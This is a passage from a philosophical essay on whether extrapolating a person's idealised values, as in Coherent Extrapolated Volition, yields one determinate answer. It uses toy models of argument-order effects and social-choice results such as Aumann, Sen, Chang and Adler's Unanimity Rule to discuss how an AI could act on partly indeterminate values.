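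Finally, Sobel admits that an idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide the perfect forecast. He argued in 1994 that some such forecasts are unavailable, and in 2009 he acknowledges that those problems remain.

In the LessWrong discussion *Against Utilitarianism*, someone quoted Enoch's objection but wasn't sure how relevant it was to CEV. An AI's designers need some reason to prefer one procedure to another, even though the AI can run a procedure that nobody has justified. Enoch's challenge is to give a reason that doesn't depend on already knowing where Fred should end up.

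### Where a procedure could come from

Carlsmith considers three sources. The designers could fix the procedure without reference to Fred's attitudes, they could use the procedure he favours now, or they could use the one he would favour if he were idealised. In symbols, let $g(s)$ again be the procedure that a person in state $s$ wants for themselves, and let $s_P$ be the state Fred reaches after procedure $P$. The options are then

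$$P = P^*, \qquad P = g(s), \qquad P = g(s_P)$$

where $P^*$ is a single procedure for everybody.

Full information is the natural choice for $P^*$, and Carlsmith has some sympathy for it. If there are no independent truths about value, then someone who has all the facts has nothing left to learn from the world, and so no reason to delay a decision in case they learn more. But he doubts that the result would have much authority, because a mind that could hold so much information would have to be very different from his own. He imagines a version of himself with an ideally efficient brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns off tiny mirror-like machines. It can't explain the appeal to him, though it says that the patterns are a bit like happiness, compares them to abstract jazz, and admits that they probably aren't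 conscious. If he would rather create a world of happy puppies, it tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

Carlsmith contrasts himself with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. An engineer could make the robot far more intelligent and then reread that line to check whether the goal had changed. Humans have no such line, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, whatever comes out of the procedure is what the person values, so nobody can use the person's values to check that the procedure preserved them. Sobel points out that people don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have with more information, which is why visitors ask locals about restaurants. But the being with the galaxy-sized brain is too unlike a local for this example to apply to it.

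The same procedure looks strange when applied to animals. Someone deciding whether to put down a sick dog would more naturally ask whether the dog is in pain than what it would want if it understood all of physics and philosophy. If an all-knowing version of the dog has no authority over the actual dog, a defender of full information has to explain why humans are different.

More information may also fail to settle Fred's conflicts. If he can't tell from some of the facts how much his mother's feelings matter compared with a pig's, he may not be able to tell from all of them. The designers could also require him to reflect calmly, with empathy and a vivid imagination. Carlsmith asks why they should choose "a cool hour, instead of a hot one". Anger might make Fred unfair to his brother-in-law, but it might also make him take an injustice seriously. When designers treat calm as an improvement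 and anger as a bias, they put their own values into the procedure. They do this even when they choose how to weigh principles against intuitions, because giving simple principles more weight favours some moral views over others.

Designers could avoid imposing their values by using $g(s)$, the procedure Fred favours now. If he trusts calm reflection more than anger, they would use calm reflection. But his views about procedures may conflict, as his views about ham do. Carlsmith says that using an idealisation to resolve that conflict is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it with the best system.

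Suppose Fred does favour just one procedure. He wants a few simple principles to decide everything, and these turn out to leave no room for caring more about his mother than about a stranger. In ordinary life, he could take this as a reason to doubt the procedure. If his present wish for simple principles defines his idealised values, he can't, because the procedure determines which of his other attitudes are right, so none of them can count against it. His wish has become infallible just because it is about procedures. The same would be true if he wanted to stop enquiring tomorrow and keep his present beliefs for good, or to stare at the rotating patterns that hack the brain.

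Most people would object that Fred wouldn't want to look at the patterns if he were wiser. This objection appeals to $g(s_P)$, the procedure he would favour after idealisation. The condition becomes $P = g(s_P)$, which is circular because $P$ appears on both sides. Circular conditions can still have solutions, as $x = x^2$ does at 0 and 1, but this one probably has far too many. If someone brainwashes Fred into caring only about paperclips, the new Fred will recommend the process that made him, because it leads to people who want paperclips. Carlsmith concludes that approving of oneself is too easy to count for much.

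Checking each step from outside leads to a regress. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years, where another ten copies must approve each step of their reasoning. He can always ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or why nobody checks the checkers. Anyone with a limited computer has to stop somewhere, and this practical limit is a good reason to stop. But then a limit that has nothing to do with Fred helps determine what his values are.

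### The novel and the bliss machine

Another of Carlsmith's cases is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Fred, who thinks of himself as an altruist, learns that it would convert him too. A fully informed Fred has presumably read the novel, so the designers have to decide whether it would educate or corrupt him.

Suppose that Fred's altruism has always come from fear of his mother's disapproval. The novel describes a character with the same fear so well that Fred recognises himself and stops pretending to care about strangers. Now suppose instead that his concern for others is as deep as anything in him. The novel makes every generous character dull and every selfish one charming, and after 600 pages he begins to find other people's troubles tedious. Many people would call the first change insight and the second something closer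 to brainwashing.

But Fred could finish the book with the same values in both cases. He writes down the same goals, calls his old self naive, and recommends the novel to his friends, so questioning him about his values won't reveal which change took place. Questioning him before he starts won't reveal it either, because he objects to becoming an egoist in both cases. His earlier objection also couldn't be a general test of brainwashing, since a slave owner might object just as strongly to a book that would turn him against slavery.

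To distinguish the two changes, the designers have to look at how the novel changed Fred's mind and decide which ways of changing a mind are legitimate. Carlsmith discusses a test that counts against any process that could have persuaded people of anything. That rules out an orator who can win over any audience to any opinion. It also seems to rule out love of one's home town, since most people would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there. The novel may pass, because it persuades people through its content and might not work for any other conclusion.

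The designers could instead tell Fred how the novel affects its readers and see whether he keeps his new values. This would probably expose some crude tricks. But ChatGPT's moral advice swayed even people who knew its source, so knowing about an influence doesn't reliably cancel it. Fred could also agree that the charming characters won him over and be grateful to them.

The bias people show when looking for someone's true self could also affect these decisions. Fewer people would call the novel brainwashing if it had used charming characters to turn egoists into altruists.

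Carlsmith's bliss machine causes even more trouble for Sobel's reply to Enoch. People who spend time in it tend to conclude that bliss is the highest good because the experience rewards their brains so strongly, though travel and romantic love work in much the same way. Fred currently cares more about other things. Sobel's standard requires him to have an accurate impression of what the machine is like, and the surest way to get one is to go in. But the experience that informs him also changes his priorities, so the designers must either leave him without a fact about one of his options or expose him to the reward along with it.

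### Small steps

A more cautious approach is to idealise Fred gradually and let him approve each change before it happens. He might first ask for a good night's sleep, then some time without money worries, then a better memory. He passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, and in each state he has to endorse the move to the next. This avoids the worst of the self-approval problem, because if Fred is brainwashed, his gratitude afterwards doesn't count as approval. Fred the altruist can also refuse to read the novel.

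The first few steps are fairly safe. Hardly anyone thinks their values are clearer when they are exhausted or afraid, and people already put off important decisions until they have slept. If only tiredness or lack of time keeps Fred from an answer, small steps could reach it without imposing much on him. But the order of the steps may still matter, and a Fred who has never had to worry about money might slowly lose some of his sympathy for people who do.

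Later steps are harder to justify. Suppose each step reduces Fred's concern for strangers by 1%, and he accepts each one because the change is too small to bother him. After 100 steps, he has $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the concern he started with. The original Fred might have refused that change if offered it all at once. The designers could require the original Fred's approval for the total change as well as his approval for each step, which would prevent this drift. But he can only approve what he can understand, so the rule would also stop him from learning anything he would have to become much wiser to appreciate.

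It would also protect his mistakes. The slave owner could refuse every step that leads away from slavery, and the small steps he accepted would leave him better rested and better informed when he defended it. Being open to large changes risks little for someone who is very unsure of their values, but someone with firm convictions could lose a lot. So how cautious the procedure should be depends on how much the person's present convictions deserve to survive, which is one of the questions the procedure was meant to settle.

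### Borrowed standards

Physics, statistics and mathematics have answers that people can check. The designers could find out which habits of reasoning work best in these fields and have Fred use the same habits to think about value. The great advantage is that nobody would be choosing the habits for their moral results. This approach would also exclude many bad procedures, because a mind that accepts contradictions, or that can be persuaded of anything by rotating patterns, will also make mistakes in arithmetic.

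Carlsmith asks why standards that are good for finding truth should apply to values if, as anti-realists hold, there is no independent truth about values to find. Simplicity is one such standard. Suppose Fred is choosing between "reduce suffering" and "reduce suffering, but look after your own mother first". A statistician removes an extra term from a model if it doesn't improve predictions about new data, because the term was probably fitting noise. She can do this because the data came from a process that she is trying to model. For the anti-realist, there is nothing comparable that Fred's concern for his mother is supposed to match, so no test could show that it is noise.

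He may still want to think about morality as carefully as he thinks about bridges. Many people do, and this gives the borrowed standards some authority for them. But that authority comes from their present attitudes, and the standards can conflict with their other attitudes, as they would for Fred if he had to choose between simplicity and his mother.

The borrowed standards are more useful for the factual questions in moral thinking, such as how much pigs suffer or what a policy would do. They don't settle how much weight to give the answers, so two versions of Fred could be equally good physicists and still disagree about eating ham.

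Designers could combine borrowed standards with small steps, and a procedure that passed both tests would be much better than an arbitrary one. But it could still allow the novel. The borrowed standards don't exclude it, because reading it wouldn't make Fred any worse at statistics. Small steps exclude it only if Fred refuses to read it, which depends on what he is like when someone offers it to him. He refuses if he is protective of his altruism that day, but if he believes that an honest person should be willing to read any honest book, he approves the step and becomes an egoist.

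## Does reflection end in one place?

Suppose the designers have chosen a procedure that eventually lets Fred read every book and hear every argument. The procedure will include the novel that turns altruists into egoists, however he feels about it today, so only when he reads it can vary. If the timing doesn't affect where he ends up, Fred has one endpoint self. Otherwise he has several, and an AI that runs the procedure once will find only one of them.

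### When order can't matter

An example with numbers shows why the order of evidence doesn't matter under Bayes' rule. Suppose Fred wants to know whether the pigs on a certain farm are in pain, and he starts with even odds. A vet has written a report that would be three times as likely if they were in pain, so it multiplies his odds by 3. The farm's records would be half as likely if they were in pain, so they multiply his odds by ½:

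$$1 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 1.5$$

Either way, he ends with odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%. This still works if the two pieces of evidence overlap, for example because the vet had read the farm's records. Whichever piece Fred sees second then counts for a different amount, but the total depends only on how likely the two are together:

$$P(E_1 \mid H)\,P(E_2 \mid E_1, H) = P(E_2 \mid H)\,P(E_1 \mid E_2, H)$$

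Here $H$ is the hypothesis that the pigs are in pain, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the report and the records. The same equation holds for the hypothesis that the pigs aren't in pain.

Fred's starting probabilities determine what he should conclude from any combination of evidence, and nothing he reads changes that. Moral arguments would work the same way if each one added a fixed amount to his support for a principle, whatever he believed beforehand. But some arguments persuade only people who already half agree. Hearing one argument can therefore change how Fred responds to the next, so the order can matter even if he never forgets anything.

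### An invented model with two arguments

A small model shows how this could happen. Its numbers are invented and don't come from any experiment. Let $x$ be Fred's support for the principle that people should look after their own family before strangers, where 0 means that he rejects it and 1 means that he accepts it completely. He hears two arguments, each as many times as he likes:

- **Argument A** appeals to what his mother means to him. It moves $x$ halfway to 1, but it persuades him only if $x$ is at least 0.4.
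- **Argument B** asks him to imagine being the stranger. It halves $x$, but it persuades him only if $x$ is at most 0.6.

If Fred starts at 0.5 and hears A first, his support rises to 0.75. B can then no longer persuade him, and his support moves closer to 1 each time he hears A again. If he hears B first, his support falls to 0.25, A can no longer persuade him, and his support ends up at 0.

| Starting support | Ends at, if he hears A first | Ends at, if he hears B first |
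|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Order matters only for people who start between 0.4 and 0.6, so only they lack a determinate answer. If Fred starts at 0.7 and a neighbour starts at 0.3, they will still disagree after both have heard everything, but each will have a determinate answer.

Order matters for the people in the middle because they are open to both arguments. If A persuaded only people whose support was at least 0.6, and B only people whose support was at most 0.4, neither argument would persuade anyone in between, and order would never matter. So Fred's open-mindedness could make his values less determinate, if the first argument he accepts makes him less open to the other.

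Adding an argument can also make order matter where it didn't before. Suppose Fred starts at 0.7 and will at some point hear argument C, which lowers his support by 0.2 the first time he hears it, whatever he thinks at the time. If he hears C first, he drops to 0.5, and B can then take him to 0. If he hears A first, he rises to 0.85, C brings him down to 0.65, and B still can't persuade him. His answer was determinate when A and B were the only arguments, so even if order doesn't matter for the arguments people know about, it might matter once others are added.

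### Reflection that never settles

Now remove the thresholds, so that both arguments persuade Fred every time. If he starts at 0.5 and hears A and B in turn, his support goes to 0.75, 0.375, 0.688, 0.344 and so on. It soon swings between two values. If $x$ is his support just after hearing B, then hearing A and B again has to bring him back to the same place:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1+x}{2}\right) = x, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{1}{3}$$

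Hearing A then moves him to 2/3, hearing B moves him back to 1/3, and this repeats forever. Wherever Fred starts, he approaches this same cycle, because each pair of arguments removes three-quarters of his remaining distance from it. His original view therefore stops mattering, but he never reaches a conclusion.

If he hears the arguments in random order, his support records that order. In binary notation, hearing A puts a 1 in front of the digits of $x$, and hearing B puts a 0. After 20 arguments, the first 20 digits list what he has heard, most recent first, and his starting view contributes less than a millionth to his support.

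It is easy to make Fred settle, but where he settles can depend on the order in which he hears the arguments or how often he hears each one. Suppose he starts at 0.5, hears each argument once, and then stops listening. He stays at 0.375 if he heard A first and at 0.625 if he heard B first. Or suppose the first argument he hears determines his support completely, the second moves him halfway, the third moves him a third of the way, and so on. His support then equals A's share of the hearings. It settles at ½ if he keeps hearing the two in turn, but at ⅔ if he hears A twice as often. An ideal Fred would ignore repetition, but he would need a way to tell whether a new essay repeats an old argument or improves on it.

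### What convergence requires

For Fred's reflection to converge, two things have to be true. His changes of mind have to die out, and they have to die out in the same place for every order in which the procedure might present the same considerations. If $x_n$ and $y_n$ are his support after $n$ steps in two different orders, then

$$x_n \to x^* \quad\text{and}\quad y_n \to x^*$$

for a single value $x^*$. The swinging Fred fails because he never stops changing, and the Fred with thresholds fails, if he starts in the middle, because he can stop in two places.

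When two versions of Fred who have heard different things then hear the same argument, the gap between them always halves in the model without thresholds, but it can widen in the model with thresholds. For example, with thresholds, if one Fred is at 0.75 and the other is at 0.25, hearing A moves the first to 0.875 and leaves the second at 0.25. The versions converge only if shared considerations bring them together more than differences in their histories push them apart.

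### Reasons to expect one endpoint

Every version of Fred would learn the same facts, and many of his moral opinions depend on facts. If the Fred who studied in a library and the Fred who went to sea disagree about eating pork only because they have different beliefs about pigs, full information ends the disagreement. Disagreements also end if they come only from mistakes in reasoning that either Fred would admit once someone pointed them out.

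People also dislike contradicting themselves. A reader of Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), a LessWrong post about what moral words refer to, argued that this dislike would nearly always prevail if people had enough time. But the reader allowed that someone might become so attached to an idea that giving it up would cause more discomfort than rejecting the evidence against it. Each small step away would make this person less comfortable, so the wish for consistency would keep them in the wrong place, even though they would be more comfortable if they could reach a different view. That wish can also leave the result open, as it does for someone whose preferences between lunches run in a circle.

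The best reason to expect convergence is that an idealised Fred could find out about order effects and correct for them. Suppose he starts between 0.4 and 0.6 and considers both arguments at once, adding up how far each would move him:

$$x + \frac{1-x}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

He ends at exactly ½ whatever the order, and wherever in the middle he started.

However, adding up the two effects is only one way to correct for order. If Fred starts at 0.55, A would raise his support by 0.225 and B would lower it by 0.275. He could add the two and move to 0.5. He could decide that B is the better argument, because it would move him further, and follow it to 0. Or he could conclude that two arguments with such similar force give him no good reason to move, and stay at 0.55. All three policies remove the order effect, so he needs a view about how to weigh arguments to choose between them,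 and that view could also depend on what he read first.

### Herreshoff's objection

Yudkowsky's hope for a stable answer depends on a claim about meaning. In *The Meaning of Right*, he argues that "right" refers to a huge computation that people use but can't write out. It includes their present values, arguments they haven't heard but would find persuasive, and their standards for what counts as an argument. He calls this computation "more or less" stable.

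In a 2008 comment during the same series of posts, Marcello Herreshoff objected that there is no particular reason to expect extrapolation to be coherent. He expected butterfly effects, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. For instance, your mood when you hear an argument "could influence which of the arguments you came to trust". If so, which arguments would persuade Fred depends on which ones have already persuaded him, and so isn't fixed in advance.

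In the model, suppose a bad mood makes Fred respond as if his support were 0.05 lower than it is, and a good mood makes him respond as if it were 0.05 higher. B can now persuade him up to 0.65 and A can persuade him down to 0.35, so the range of starting points that don't lead to a single answer grows from 0.2 to 0.3. But if he starts at 0.7, he still ends at 1 in any mood. Small influences make a lasting difference only to someone near a point where his answer could go either way.

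Herreshoff's objection therefore shows that Fred's reflection may not converge, but not how many of his values this affects. Yudkowsky replied that CEV acts only where there is coherence, but later critics on LessWrong doubt that there is much.

Carlsmith makes a similar objection with a more ordinary example. You meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency in Delaware. You move there with her, read Seneca and make friends with libertarians. Someone who met Suzy ten years later might eventually read the same books and meet the same people, but by then they might find Seneca cold. Carlsmith suggests that such contingency could persist under idealisation, even if the idealised person eventually has every experience.

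An idealised Fred could reread Seneca, knowing that he was in love the first time. This would help if love had distorted his judgment of the book, but less if love had led him to value what Seneca describes, because he would still hold those values when he reread it.

### Changes that can't be undone

In the models so far, Fred can always hear another argument. Suppose instead that he can edit his own brain so that no further argument affects his opinion, and that he does so as soon as his support goes above 0.7 or below 0.3. In the model without thresholds, he swings back and forth for ever if he starts at 0.5. Once he can make this edit, he fixes his support at 0.75 if he hears A first and at 0.25 if he hears B first, so the first argument he hears settles his opinion permanently.

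The procedure could forbid such edits until Fred has reflected for a very long time. That would protect him from acting too early, but it wouldn't give him one answer if he never settles. If Fred hears the arguments in turn a thousand times and then fixes his opinion, he will end near 2/3 or 1/3, depending on which argument he heard last.

Fred could close off his options without brain surgery. He could choose an adviser who shares his current views, join a community that shuns doubters, or adopt an idea that makes every criticism of it look like proof that the critic is corrupt. Any of these might keep him from returning to a question he would have answered differently a year later.

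An idea that nobody can give up might also produce convergence. Carlsmith imagines one that takes over every version of a person on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it. Fred's endpoint selves would then all agree, but only because none of them could give the idea up, so their agreement would be no evidence that the idea had any authority over Fred today. Convergence removes one reason to doubt an extrapolation, but someone still has to judge whether Fred got there by acceptable steps.

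### The revived discussion of 2025 and 2026

These questions have become more pressing as people plan for AI that could do much of their reflecting for them. In 2025, a reader of *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* who was worried about whether AI would be competent at philosophy reported returning to Dai's suggestion that reflection diverges. The most detailed recent argument appears in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Forum users discussed the essay again in April 2026, when Tremlett (2026) used *Better Futures Highlight Week* to invite questions about its series.

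MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly ask whether different people would come to share the correct moral view and act on it, and they think this is unlikely. Several of their arguments also apply to the possible selves of one person.

*Convergence and Compromise* points out that people who agree now may simply not have reflected for long. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles they may not be. A footnote models reflection as a random walk on a plane, where the expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time. If two versions of Fred were one unit apart after a year, they would be about 10 units apart after a century and 1,000 after a million years.

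This illustrates well how divergence could happen, but it assumes that nothing pulls the walkers back. Suppose that every step also takes Fred a tenth of the way back towards some fixed point. His typical distance from that point then levels off at about 2.3 times the length of one random step, however long he reflects. Without the pull, it would be about 100 times that length after 10,000 steps. Even a weak pull therefore prevents most of the divergence, if anything provides one. Evidence does so for Fred's factual beliefs. If there are independent truths about value, they might do so for his values too. Otherwise, the pull has to come from something in Fred that reflection doesn't remove, such as a lasting dislike of suffering.

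Forethought also argues that people who agree now may have differences that appear only when they have the power to get exactly what they want. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both build hospitals. With much better technology, the first might aim for an undifferentiated state of bliss in which people hardly have preferences, and the second would regard that as a disaster. Fred could half believe both theories without noticing, because the same actions have always fit both. His consistent support for hospitals would then be little evidence of what he wants after everyone is healthy.

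Even if every version of Fred settled on the same theory, the details might remain open. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these details free parameters. They include which experiences count as best, how to trade one good against another, and how quickly extra amounts of a good lose value. Reflection has free parameters of its own, such as how far from his present views Fred is willing to go. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't see why people with different starting intuitions would all set these parameters the same way.

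This argument is weaker for one person than for many, because all of Fred's possible selves start with the same intuitions. They may well agree that suffering is bad and that his mother matters. But Fred has probably never had an attitude that determines whether a second century of happy life is worth 80% or 85% as much as the first, so their shared intuitions can't settle that. A commenter in a 2024 LessWrong exchange similarly compared extrapolation to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many separate hollows at the bottom. In this picture, modest improvements would lead Fred in a consistent direction, but unlimited ones could take him to any of many different endpoints.

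MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a very narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so small differences between theories lose most of the possible value. If they are right, Fred's endpoint selves could agree on nearly everything and still regard each other's ideal worlds as mostly wasted. If many futures are nearly as good as the best, these selves could live happily with each other's choices.

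### How to tell convergence from divergence

Superintelligent AI might eventually let people test this directly. Forethought expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points and with different methods. If the starting point stayed the same and only the order and small accidents varied, the pattern of results would help to show what kind of process Fred's reflection is:

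| What happens across many runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Differences shrink to nothing | One endpoint, or one trap that catches every run |
| Differences stay small but never disappear | A pull towards some point, with continuing noise |
| Differences keep growing | A random walk, with nothing to pull Fred back |
| Runs form separate groups, and each group stays put | Several endpoint selves |
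| Each run goes on changing its mind | No endpoint |

The experimenters would have to avoid stopping too early, because a slow approach to one answer can look like permanent disagreement. They could check by having members of two groups meet and share everything they had read. If the members then came to agree, their earlier disagreement was due to missing information or mistakes. If they understood each other perfectly and still disagreed, their views would be separate endpoints.

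Varying the starting point is riskier. Dai has pointed out that an AI can't learn a person's complete and consistent values just by placing them in simulated environments with false memories and watching what they do, because different life experiences may turn them into a different person with different values. If the experimenters give Fred false memories of a childhood at sea, they may learn the values of a sailor who resembles him. To test whether Fred's own values are determinate, they should start every run from Fred as he is now.

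Researchers could try a smaller version with real people today. They could measure how strongly participants support a moral principle, give them good arguments on both sides in random order, and ask again months later, once everyone has heard all the arguments. If each argument adds a fixed amount, the order should make no difference by then. If people are more like Fred with thresholds, the order should leave a lasting gap among those who began in the middle, and little or none among those who began with firm views. The philosophers who showed order effects never got a chance to correct for them. The researchers could give participants that chance by telling them about the effect, then see whether they correct for it in the same direction.

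A person can hear an argument for the first time only once, so such an experiment would have to compare similar people rather than test the same person with both orders. It could estimate how common order dependence is, but not identify which people would have reached different views. It would also cover only months of ordinary thought, so if the groups' views converged, that would be encouraging about familiar questions but less so about what kind of successor AI Fred would want.

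## Acting on values that stay partly indeterminate

An AI may have to act for Fred before anyone knows how many endpoint selves he has, or after finding several. Suppose it has run his reflection many times, and every run ends with one of three people: a scholar, a sailor, or a villager who never left home. Fred owns a small island and wants the AI to decide what to do with it. These invented scores show how much each self values the options:

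| Option | Scholar | Sailor | Villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: cover the island with a university | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Q: build a village with a small library and leave some coast wild | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R: leave the whole island wild | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| S: cover it with paperclip factories | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three selves prefer P, Q and R to S, so S comes last however much each self counts. The AI can therefore rule out S using only the order in which each self ranks the options, without knowing the exact scores.

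To choose among the other three, the AI could average the scores, but the winner depends on how it does so:

| Method | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.33 | 6 | 5.33 | Q |
| 0.7 for the scholar, 0.15 for each of the others | 7.35 | 6 | 3.5 | P |
| Equal weights, with the scholar's scores multiplied by ten | 32.33 | 24 | 11.33 | P |

If the sailor gets the weight of 0.7 instead, R wins. The AI could set the weights by counting runs, so that the scholar gets 0.7 if 700 runs out of 1,000 end with him. But he may turn up so often only because the programmers started most of the runs in a library.

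The scale is just as much of a problem. The scholar's scores represent how he ranks the options and which gambles between them he would accept. Scores ten times as large would represent the same choices, so no one can tell from his choices whether the university is worth 9 or 90 to him. Yet just doubling his scores makes P win, by 25 to 24.

The AI could try to put the selves on a common scale by giving each one's best option a 1 and worst option a 0. Q then wins with a total of 2.33, against 2.06 each for P and R. But suppose the list also includes a bombing range, which the scholar and the villager score at 0 and the sailor at −91. This stretches the sailor's scale so much that the differences between his other options almost vanish. P now beats Q by 2.76 to 2.64, so adding an option that none of them would choose has changed what happens to the island.

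### Preferences with gaps

Standard theories of choice assume that preferences are complete, which means that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. The economist Robert Aumann dropped this assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Without it, a single set of scores can still give a higher number to whatever the person prefers, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Several sets of scores can do better, if a person prefers $x$ to $y$ only when all of them agree:

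$$x \succ y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u_i(x) > u_i(y) \text{ for every } i$$

If each $u_i$ is one of Fred's endpoint selves, the result ranks S below everything else and does not rank P, Q and R against one another. This partial ranking could be a definite fact about Fred. An extrapolation that returned it with its gaps would be well defined, while averaging would fill the gaps with comparisons that the facts about him don't contain.

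An AI can still act on a ranking with gaps. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal one, which no alternative beats. P, Q and R are all maximal, but none is optimal. In Sen's example, a donkey that can't rank two haystacks would do better to eat either one than to starve while looking for the better one.

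Sen also distinguished tentative gaps, which more thought or information could fill, from gaps where there is no ranking to find. The AI has a reason to keep reflecting on Fred's behalf if his gap is tentative, but otherwise further reflection only delays the decision. It may be hard to tell which kind of gap he has, for the same reason it is hard to tell a hidden rule from an incomplete one.

Gaps can also cause trouble over a series of choices. Suppose the AI plans a university, swaps that plan for a wild island, and then swaps the island for a university with a leaking roof. Neither swap goes against Fred's ranking, but all three selves prefer the original university to the one they end up with. The AI can avoid this by remembering what it has turned down and refusing anything that all the selves consider worse than an option it turned down. Where it ends up will then depend partly on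 which option it considered first.

The philosopher Ruth Chang doesn't think every such case is a gap. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Part of her argument uses small improvements. Suppose Fred can't call the university better or worse than the wild island. If they were exactly equal, a better kettle in the university kitchen would make the university the right choice, but he would be just as torn, so they aren't equal. Averaging with equal weights misses this, because it gives P and R the same score, and the better kettle would then settle the choice.

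That argument rules out equality but leaves open whether the options are comparable at all. Chang thinks they are, because very unequal options of different kinds are easy to compare. Mozart was clearly more creative than a dreadful sculptor. If we imagine the sculptor improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one tiny step makes the comparison impossible. Critics reply that "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is, and that we should expect vagueness to mislead us when we reason through a series of tiny steps.

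If P and R were on a par, Fred could reasonably commit himself to either. But his endpoint selves don't think they are. The scholar thinks P is much better and the sailor thinks R is, so whichever Fred commits himself to, one of them regards his choice as a serious mistake.

### Advisers who still disagree

The legal scholar Matthew Adler studied a similar problem about different people. On some theories in ethics, the moral facts consist of what fully informed and impartial advisers would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asked what the moral facts would be if those advisers disagreed. He wanted a rule that turns their rankings into a moral ranking and meets these conditions:

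1. If every adviser prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ is better. If every adviser ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, then $x$ is at least as good.
2. Every adviser counts equally.
3. How $x$ compares with $y$ depends only on how the advisers rank those two.
4. The rule works for every possible pattern of disagreement.

The moral ranking can't be circular, but it can leave some pairs of options unranked. Adler proves that with three or more options, only one rule meets all the conditions. This rule, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, counts $x$ as at least as good as $y$ only if every adviser ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that no rule meets a very similar list of conditions if the final ranking must be complete, so a solution is possible only because the ranking can be incomplete.

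The Unanimity Rule puts S last and doesn't rank P, Q and R. A majority vote would be less cautious and pick Q, because the sailor and the villager prefer Q to P, and the scholar and the villager prefer Q to R. But the vote works here only because the options run from fully built to fully wild and each self likes an option less the further it is from his favourite. If the selves instead ranked the options P-Q-R, Q-R-P and R-P-Q, majorities would prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. The AI would then give Fred circular preferences, like the ones he has about lunch, even though each self's preferences were consistent.

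Adler accepts that majority voting can meet his other conditions where such patterns can't occur. But he thinks the same pattern of rankings should give the same result whatever the options are. If enough situations allow every pattern of disagreement, this requirement makes the Unanimity Rule apply everywhere. He admits that someone might think the rule makes too many options incomparable and give up the third condition to avoid it.

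The result doesn't transfer perfectly to one person's endpoint selves. It is fair to count each person once, but it isn't clear how to count selves. If two versions of the scholar differ only in where they would put the chapel, someone has to decide whether they get one vote or two. The Unanimity Rule doesn't need these weights, since duplicates can't affect whether everyone agrees. But a single dissenter can prevent agreement, such as a version of Fred who loves paperclips because he has seen the spirals that hack the brain, so someone still has to decide which selves must agree.

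Adler also doubts that averaging moral preferences makes sense. People readily say that treating Ron's chronic headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but it would be strange to say that he should give to one charity over another because it makes a bigger difference to his "moral satisfaction". Adler concludes that there may be no facts about the strength of moral preferences for the numbers to measure. This seems to go too far, because people do say that murder is much worse than lying. But such remarks alone don't show that the gap between murder and lying is as large for the scholar as for the sailor.

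Fred's selves have an advantage over Adler's advisers because they share a past. The AI could ask each of them how the island compares with something they all remember, such as the summer Fred spent there as a boy. That would give a common unit if the summer still mattered equally to all three, but the sailor may now treasure it and the scholar may think he wasted it.

The Unanimity Rule undermines the claim that moral facts exist only if all idealised people agree about everything. Adler points out that the rule produces some moral facts even when these people disagree widely. For example, they might all rank a world without torture above one with torture, but disagree about whether a loss of liberty is worse than physical pain.

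### Keeping options open

CEV's rules for uncertain wishes make it easier to stop things than to start them, and they leave unpredictable choices open. In this they work much like unanimity. Yudkowsky also imagined the AI setting a few background rules that people can understand, rather than optimising every detail of their lives. On Fred's island, the AI would prevent the paperclip factories and leave the rest to Fred.

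This is sensible when one of the outcomes is an irreversible disaster. But keeping options open favors one of Fred's selves over the other. He can build on a wild island later, but he can't easily turn a university back into a wild island. An AI that waits therefore chooses R for as long as it waits. That suits the sailor much better than the scholar, whose university would be delayed forty years if Fred took that long to decide.

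Giving "no" more weight than "yes" has a similar bias. If the island is wild today, the sailor can say no to the university and get exactly what he wants. If the island already has a university, the same rule protects the scholar. The AI could let each self veto any option he scores below 3, which leaves only Q. But someone has to choose that threshold, and a score of 3 means the same thing for each self only if their scales are comparable.

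Yudkowsky had a different worry about these rules. If major changes need wide agreement, the programmers' first design could become almost impossible to replace, because changing that requirement would need wide agreement too. He thought people should have to compromise when they write the rules of their world, but not when they decide how to write them. He therefore stopped requiring such wide agreement in CEV's starting procedure.

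### Tolerance

Carlsmith suggests that people who appeal to idealised selves could tolerate a lot of indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. Similarly, he says, it would be a mistake for him to torture cats or devote his life to eating bricks, because hardly any plausible version of him would want to. He adds that any of his idealised selves might create a better world than he would without further reflection. Suppose today's Fred would turn the island into a car park, which all three selves score at 1. An AI that picked P, Q or R at random would then do better than Fred by all three selves' standards.

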